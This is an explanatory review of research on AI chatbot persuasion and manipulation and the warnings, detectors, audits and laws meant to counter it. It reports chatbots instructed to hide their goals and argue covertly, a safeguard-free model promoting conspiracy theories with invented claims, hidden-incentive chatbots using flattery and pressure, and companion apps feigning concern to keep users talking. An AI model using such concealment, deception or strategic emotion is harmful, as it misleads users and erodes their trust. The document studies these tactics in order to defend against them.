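Learning what a chatbot is trying to do roughly halves how far people's opinions move towards its position, at least in a short conversation about politics.

The idea that seeing a motive protects people comes from consumer research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn how advertisers and salespeople work and use this knowledge to cope with them. Suppose a salesman tells a customer that a coat suits her. If she recognises the compliment as a sales tactic, she can judge whether it is fair and decide how to respond. She may ignore it, think less of the salesman, or buy the coat anyway because she likes it. Researchers usually take the model to predict resistance, but it also allows for people to see the motive and go along with it.

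The protection depends on noticing the motive. According to *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani reported in 2000 that whether people notice depends on how easily a motive comes to mind and how much attention they have to spare. Someone reading a chatbot's messages and typing replies presumably has less attention left to consider the motive behind the messages.

Most experiments on chatbot persuasion measure how much people's beliefs change, not whether people can spot a strategic display, and most of the chatbots argue about policy. These experiments can still show how much a visible motive affects persuasion and how much of the persuasion depends on emotion.

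### When people learn the aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested the model's prediction directly in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 adults in the UK each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it, and told everyone that a campaign was behind the chatbot. One group learned nothing more. A second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which were to argue for the policy using facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in.

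Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. The label probably made no difference because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. Those who had read the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier.

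These results fit the persuasion knowledge model. But everyone knew about the campaign and so had a general idea of the motive, which means the experiment measures only the effect of adding details. One detail was the instruction to hide the goal, which may have put people off more than the goal itself.

A vaguer warning can work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They told some participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and this warning reduced belief shift by 48%. Adding which side the chatbot would take gave no significant extra protection, so most of the protection seems to come from the reminder that there might be a motive.

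In one of these experiments, the chatbot used either factual or emotional appeals, chosen at random. The researchers found no significant variation in the warning's effect across all their comparisons, which included both kinds of appeal. This is only weak evidence that seeing the motive also helps against emotional appeals, because the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

People don't always resist persuasion when they know their partner's position is fixed. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as hard-coded, so there seemed little point in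 arguing with it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* similarly reports that people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, by contrast, argued back more once they knew the chatbot's aim. People may resist a position when they see it as someone's attempt to influence them, but not when they see it as simply how the machine works. The effect Tomaino describes may also be limited to certain topics, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research in which chatbots were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were AI or human.

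### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a hidden campaign was far less persuasive than a single open conversation. One might expect the opposite if seeing the motive halves persuasion, because a chatbot that hides its motive should then persuade best.

Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

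Eight weeks of covert argument did not persuade people more than one open conversation did. This suggests that hiding a motive is not a decisive advantage, though it should help a persuader by giving people no reason to resist.

But the covert and open approaches differed in more than secrecy. The covert chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up, so someone who never mentioned the policy would have heard no argument. It also had to fit its case into answers to other questions, while the open conversation could stay on the subject. The open conversation came at the end, so its arguments were probably fresher in people's minds. People who have just faced an open attempt at persuasion may also guess what answer the researchers expect.

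Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use an older distinction that helps here. To change their mind, a person must first receive an argument and then accept it. Suppose the covert arguments were just as convincing as the open conversation to anyone who received them in full. The difference in results would then require the share of people who received them to be

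$$\frac{0.034}{0.36}\approx 0.09$$

The whole gap could arise if only about one user in eleven got the equivalent of a full conversation on the policy. The experiment therefore shows that hiding a motive doesn't make up for a lack of exposure, but it doesn't show that hiding a motive makes an argument weaker.

The study's abstract doesn't say whether users noticed the slant. If many did, their resistance might explain part of the weak result. If few did, the slant had little effect even though most users missed it.

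Lack of exposure may also explain why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though the effect is strong within them. Researchers pay participants to sit through an argument, and few people would otherwise spend 15 minutes with a political chatbot.

### Champion debaters against a chatbot

Once people have the conversation, chatbots are more persuasive than trained humans. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten policies, such as keeping the monarchy, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

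The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight paid hours to research them and could win up to £1,000. Some returned for a second experiment after coaching that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group shifted opinions, in points out of 100, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

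| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human or AI. The partner's position must have been fairly obvious, because it argued for one side for about 14 minutes. But the AI used a strategy from earlier research, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that the original prompt for that strategy told the model not to reveal its goal. People could therefore see which side their partner was on without knowing whether it was an AI or what instructions it had. Since no group learned the AI's instructions, the experiments can't show how much knowing them would have protected people.

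A follow-up survey, which the researchers added in a later version of the paper, found that the effects had faded substantially within months, whether a human or an AI had done the persuading.

### Facts or rapport?

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

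The limit also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned, each by about 12 points. It lowered ratings of how well they felt understood by 7 points and of enjoyment by 6. People thought the limited AI seemed more human, although it persuaded them less.

Across the groups of humans and AIs, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion. This figure describes differences between group averages, not the share of persuasion that came from facts. The limit on message length also left less room for warmth, so it didn't completely isolate the effect of information. More importantly, the researchers had told the AI to persuade with information because earlier work had found this most effective. An AI told to build rapport might have relied more on that, though perhaps with less success.

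If rapport were a major part of chatbot persuasion, a conversation should work much better than a single message, which gives the reader little chance to form a relationship. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring the message to the reader worked much better than one generic message. But the advantage of conversation may depend on the model and the topic.

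A review of earlier studies leaves this question open. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 people and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied greatly between studies. The model, the topic and whether there was a conversation together explained 82% of that variation, but none was significant alone, and with only 12 results, the close fit may be partly due to chance. The meta-analysis didn't compare emotional appeals with factual ones, and its search ended in May 2025, so it missed the newer models that beat the debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots outperformed campaign advertisements, though some models were more persuasive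 than others.

### Invented facts and growing trust

Information can persuade people even when it is false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory, and was free to lie. When it misled people, the researchers waited until afterwards to tell them.

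Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot debunked it. About 27% of the promoting chatbot's main factual claims were false, yet people rated it no more biased than the debunking one. They also thought its arguments were better and found it more collaborative. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and by 0.37 after debunking.

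The promoter may have seemed more collaborative because it supported an idea that people already half believed. Seeming collaborative doesn't seem to have been essential to changing beliefs, since the debunker seemed more adversarial and changed them about as much.

The clearest evidence of how the chatbot persuaded people comes from a change to its instructions. The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, raised belief by 11.9 points. When Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate information, it raised belief by 4.6 points, while debunking remained about as effective as before. The chatbot was still told to persuade, so much of its earlier success probably came from false or misleading claims. The new instruction might also have made it argue less forcefully.

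In a second conversation after the first experiment, people learned that the chatbot had misled them and received corrections to its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This shows that people could recover from the deception, but because they also received corrections, it doesn't show how much learning the motive alone would have helped.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, the chatbot that lied about conspiracies was manipulative. But someone excellent at spotting strategic warmth could still have believed its invented evidence. They would have needed to check its claims to protect themselves.

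### Where emotion may matter more

A simple calculation shows how much it would help to detect strategic emotion. Suppose a chatbot has an effect *E*, a share *s* of that effect comes from strategic emotional displays, and the user spots a share *r* of those displays. If spotting a display removes its influence, the remaining effect is

$$E(1-sr)$$

If a political chatbot shifts opinion by 13 points and only a tenth of that comes from emotion, a user who spotted every strategic display would still move by 11.7 points. If emotion accounted for 80% of the effect, spotting half of the displays would reduce the shift to 7.8 points. No experiment has measured the share that comes from emotion (*s*), but the evidence on policy arguments suggests that it is small for them.

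Emotion might matter more when a chatbot is used to get people to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, people talked with an AI or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave about 17p more and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 6p more. This 11p difference is better established than the paper's description of the AI as nearly three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from almost nothing to 13p.

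People could hardly miss the aim of a chat partner who kept talking about a charity and the good that donations do, so an obvious motive evidently didn't stop them from giving. The role of emotion is less clear. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but people also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions and for making them think they would regret not giving. The gaps were largest for helping people plan how to give and for building on small commitments. People rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, so these ratings may partly reflect a generally good impression of it.

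Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to take political action than at changing their opinions. That evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested eight persuasion strategies. What changes someone's opinion may therefore not get them to sign a petition or give money. The donations were also small and came from money people had just received, and several months later the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving.

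Emotion is most likely to be the main means of persuasion in personal relationships. A companion app that begs a user to stay offers few facts the user could check. It also doesn't have to wait for a topic to come up, as the covert political chatbot did, because its users have chosen to talk to it and often talk about the relationship. Personal advice may fall in between. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied chatbots that tried to steer people's decisions about purchases and personal conflicts, where people may have to weigh both facts and feelings.

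People in relationships with chatbots would benefit most from detecting strategic emotion, but only if recognizing it also weakens its effect. That is doubtful for attached users, some of whom suspect a commercial motive and still believe the affection is real. In the policy experiments, by contrast, people who learned the motive had little reason to want the chatbot's arguments to be true.

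## Can warnings and detection tools help?

Warnings during a conversation can greatly reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence. No experiment seems to have shown that they help people tell a manipulative chatbot from an honest one, and the largest test of such warnings didn't include an honest chatbot.

### Flags that name each tactic

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they chose from a short list. The chatbot had a harmful hidden incentive, like the one Shen and colleagues built. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions.

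Of the 488 people, 250 used a normal chat interface and 238 used one called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it put a small tag under each reply that used a manipulative tactic, labelling the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who clicked on the reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic (flattery, for instance), how the tactic might be influencing them and which hidden incentive it might serve.

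| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the chatbot's aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| "Good intentions" (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Sincere (1–7) | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Capable (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Plan to act on the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The flags reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. Without them, people rated the chatbot's sincerity slightly above the midpoint of the scale, although it was following a hidden plan. In an earlier trial with 12 people, one participant said the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

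Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that committed it to at most one tactic and one incentive, and DISARM took its flags from that plan. A tool for the public would lack this advantage because it would have to work from the replies alone.

Everyone in the study talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the data can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate or sensitivity (*d*′). The lower sincerity ratings may come from people who recognized this chatbot's manipulation, or from people who would distrust any chatbot with such flags under its replies. Finding out which would require adding an honest chatbot and putting mistaken flags on some of its replies. The distrust may also spread to other AI assistants. By the end of the study, when everyone had learned about the hidden aim, people who had seen flags were less inclined to believe that AI assistants in general have users' best interests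 in mind (4.18, down from 4.61). That belief had barely changed among the others.

The opening notice may also have produced much of the effect. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations only together, and Orchinik and Rand's general warning cut belief shift by 48% without any flags.

Even with the flags in view, people rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives. They did so in 4.6% of their 1,927 messages, for instance by asking "are you trying to manipulate me". That figure includes the three messages each person sent before the notice appeared, but without them it would be about 7% at most. People argued with the content of the advice in 28.4% of messages and didn't push back at all in 40.5%. Those who pushed back less tended to move further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of .28), though this may be because they were easier to persuade. How often people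 confronted the chatbot about its motives wasn't reliably linked to the direction in which their beliefs moved.

### Can the text alone settle it?

Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the tactics from the chatbot's replies, without its plan. Two of the researchers separately labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled them too. To measure agreement, the team used kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that luck would produce:

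$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each labeller calls half the replies manipulative, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.4. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

The two researchers agreed with each other only moderately (κ between .352 and .486). The language model agreed with them little more than chance would predict (.010 to .106). In the half-and-half example, it would match them on 50.5% to 55.3% of replies, compared with 50% by chance.

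If two people who study manipulation disagree this much about the same replies, a user can't expect to settle the matter by reading closely. But the replies may still have contained evidence. The researchers may have agreed that a reply was pushy and disagreed about which tactic it used, and a classifier trained on labelled examples might do better, as RogueAI's did. Single replies are also harder to judge than whole conversations. Shen and colleagues' annotators read entire conversations and agreed well about whether the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive.

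### Warnings from a detector that makes mistakes

People can respond to warnings even when some are false alarms. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 replies, such as flattering the user, praising an overpriced hotel or claiming a human memory like the smell of bread. A second language model read each reply, and for some participants a cartoon dog barked when this model detected a tactic.

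Two of the researchers checked a sample of replies by hand and agreed with each other much more (κ = .78) than the DISARM labellers had. Their task was easier, because readers can see in the text that a chatbot claims to remember the smell of bread, but often can't tell whether its concern for someone serves a hidden incentive.

In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the detector missed on average 1.3 of the ten planned tactics and gave 4.1 warnings on the other 18 replies. It therefore caught 87% of the tactics and gave false alarms on 23% of the other replies, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.9.

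These warnings reduced how often people followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions from 71.7% to 53.7%. Half of the people without warnings chose the hotel with the lower rating and higher price, compared with 13% of those who were warned. When people had to write a response before they could continue, they followed 63.0% of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings.

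Yet the warnings didn't make people report more manipulation. Participants could flag any reply they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged one that used a planned tactic, and the group that benefited most flagged hardly more than the group without warnings. They may have seen no point in flagging replies that already came with a warning, but afterwards they also didn't rate manipulation as any more present than the others did. The warnings may have just made them more cautious about all suggestions, including good ones.

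Participants noticed emotional claims more often than any other tactic, but still rarely. They flagged 14.0% of the replies in which the chatbot claimed human feelings or memories and 4.0% of those in which it flattered them. They followed the suggestions that came with these tactics about equally often (73.3% and 77.0%).

### Advice from an AI lie detector

A detector is also less useful if people overrule it when it is right. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents and operations. Each account came with a verdict supposedly from an AI lie detector. The researchers had actually generated the verdicts so that they were right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. The verdicts and the participants' own judgments both used a 100-point scale from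 a confident "lie" to a confident "truth".

The researchers scored the answers by AUC, the usual measure for probes. Here, AUC is the chance that a random true account gets a higher truth rating than a random deceptive one, so guessing would score 0.5. If the ratings follow bell curves, sensitivity equals √2 × *z*(AUC).

| | AUC | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector alone | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| People advised by it | 0.76 | 1.0 |
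| Poor detector alone | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| People advised by it | 0.57 | 0.25 |

People with the poor detector were almost exactly as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges. The accurate detector helped people a great deal, but they would have done even better by copying its judgments.

People lost accuracy mainly by rejecting verdicts of "lie". When the accurate detector labelled an account a lie, people moved its rating an average of 17 points towards truth. When it labelled an account true, they moved the rating only 3 points towards a lie. They also corrected confident "lie" verdicts more than hesitant ones. This could be because a confident verdict leaves more room for correction, but people didn't correct confident "true" verdicts more than hesitant ones.

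Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their ability and are reluctant to call someone a liar. People who thought they were better than the detector did depart from its judgments more (a correlation of .34). Reluctance to accuse might matter less when the suspect is a chatbot, except perhaps for users who love it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Detectors this accurate also mostly don't exist yet, at least for human lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge 700 human statements, and the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people. The researchers also gave the models seven theories of deception. Depending on the theory, the models called between 32% and 88% of the statements true, but their accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%.

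### Can people learn to do better?

Training makes people somewhat better at detecting human lies. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) pooled 30 studies in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* and found that training raised accuracy by an average of 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would do better than about 63% of untrained people. Recognition of lies improved by 0.42 standard deviations and recognition of truths by only 0.06. Trained people therefore caught more lies without doubting more truths, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

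Training people on what liars say worked better than training them on faces and voices. Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues found in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* that people trained to spot microexpressions were no better at detecting lies than people who had received sham training or none. That is unsurprising if microexpressions are as rare as Porter's group found.

People can also learn to recognise cues without getting better at detecting lies. This happened with the older adults in *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, who had studied facial or verbal cues. In *I Told You So!*, people who knew more of the valid verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies, the opposite of the pattern in the pooled training studies.

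None of this research concerns chatbots' emotional displays. A course that taught people to judge these displays would need cues that work across different models, and the evidence for such cues is weak.

### Checks that don't depend on reading the display

Users can also check what a chatbot's emotional display depends on, rather than how sincere it sounds. The simplest check is to find out who owns the app and how it makes money. This is most informative when the company stands to gain more from some messages than from others. If a companion chatbot expresses hurt mainly when the free messages are about to run out, the timing suggests a strategy that users couldn't detect from the wording alone.

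Telling people about a chatbot's incentive may not help much on its own. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which a chatbot promoted sponsored products. Fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that it was steering them, and a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce its influence.

A better way to test a chatbot's approval is to ask the same question from the opposite side. A user who has quarrelled with a friend can start a new conversation and describe the quarrel as the friend would. If the chatbot again says that the person asking did nothing wrong, its first answer was weak evidence that the user was right. Naveed and Fain found that a chatbot with no instructions to flatter contradicted itself this way in about a quarter of conflicts. People rarely look for another view while a chatbot is advising them. Even with DISARM's flags, they asked for an alternative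 in 5.5% of messages and for sources or proof in 1.1%. A chatbot with a hidden incentive could argue the other side badly on purpose, so it is safer to ask a different chatbot or a person.

Comparing conversations works for concern as well as approval. In the mathematical model by Pahuja and colleagues, the chatbot tells 43% of users who feel fine that they are in a bad way, to keep them talking. Suppose a real app did this at random each time, and a user who felt fine said a cheerful goodbye in five fresh conversations. The chance of hearing at least one false expression of concern would be

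$$1-\left(\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^5 \approx 0.94$$

A single conversation would reveal a strategic emotional display only 43% of the time. The test requires the app's memory to be off and users to know how they feel. It would be least reliable for people who are actually distressed.

Asking the chatbot about itself is no substitute. In November 2026, Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked characters on Character.ai whether they were human, and one replied, "Yes, I am. Why do you ask?" It was playing a role, but a character that claims to be human to stay in role will presumably also claim to mean what it says.

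Outside auditors can learn much more than users can. De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 farewells from each of six apps, enough to show that pleading was far more common in some apps than in others. With the company's cooperation, an auditor could also read the system prompt, see which replies the training rewarded, and rerun the same conversations without the suspected instruction. If the pleading stopped, the auditor would know that the instruction had caused it. Researchers who evaluate warning tools need similar access, as well as honest chatbots for comparison.

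Sometimes the best response to a manipulative chatbot is to leave the conversation. Smith and colleagues worry that flags could become a "protective honeypot" by reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking. They suggest that tools should also help people start a new conversation, switch to another chatbot or stop altogether.

### What the law requires

The most common legal protection, telling users that they are talking to an AI, is also the one that depends most on users. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require this disclosure. Users have to notice the disclosure and work out what it implies, and it is the same whether the chatbot's emotional display is sincere or strategic. The laws also require procedures for responding to users who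 mention suicide, and these procedures don't depend on users noticing anything.

California's SB 243, one of these laws, lets people sue companies directly instead of waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). That right is useful only to people who realise that a chatbot has harmed them.

Ten of the twelve laws, including California's, add duties towards minors. Tobey and colleagues report that these generally require companies to take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. This requirement applies whether or not the child recognises the manipulation.

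The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the victim doesn't notice the technique, but the harm is difficult to prove. The curiosity hook that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people talking for an extra 82 seconds, and a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm without evidence of what happens over months of use.

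New York has gone furthest in restricting emotional displays themselves. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars companies from letting a chatbot suggest to minors that it has human emotions. It also bars emotional appeals, flattery and simulated personal relationships. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Brinsa notes in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that every user gets the version for minors until the company establishes that they are an adult.

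The law bans sincere and strategic displays alike, so neither the child nor the state has to work out why a chatbot produced one. Telling a minor "I enjoyed talking to you" would be as unlawful as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Public complaints depend on someone noticing a violation, but the attorney general can also learn of violations in other ways. The law doesn't define flattery, however, so officials may disagree about borderline cases as much as the DISARM labellers did. It is also unclear whether the law covers "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which makes no obvious emotional appeal.

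A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to publish a yearly assessment of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) adds that developers must show how they tried to remove those risks. This approach doesn't depend on users noticing anything, but the audits concern children's safety, so they needn't examine whether a companion's affection for an adult is strategic.
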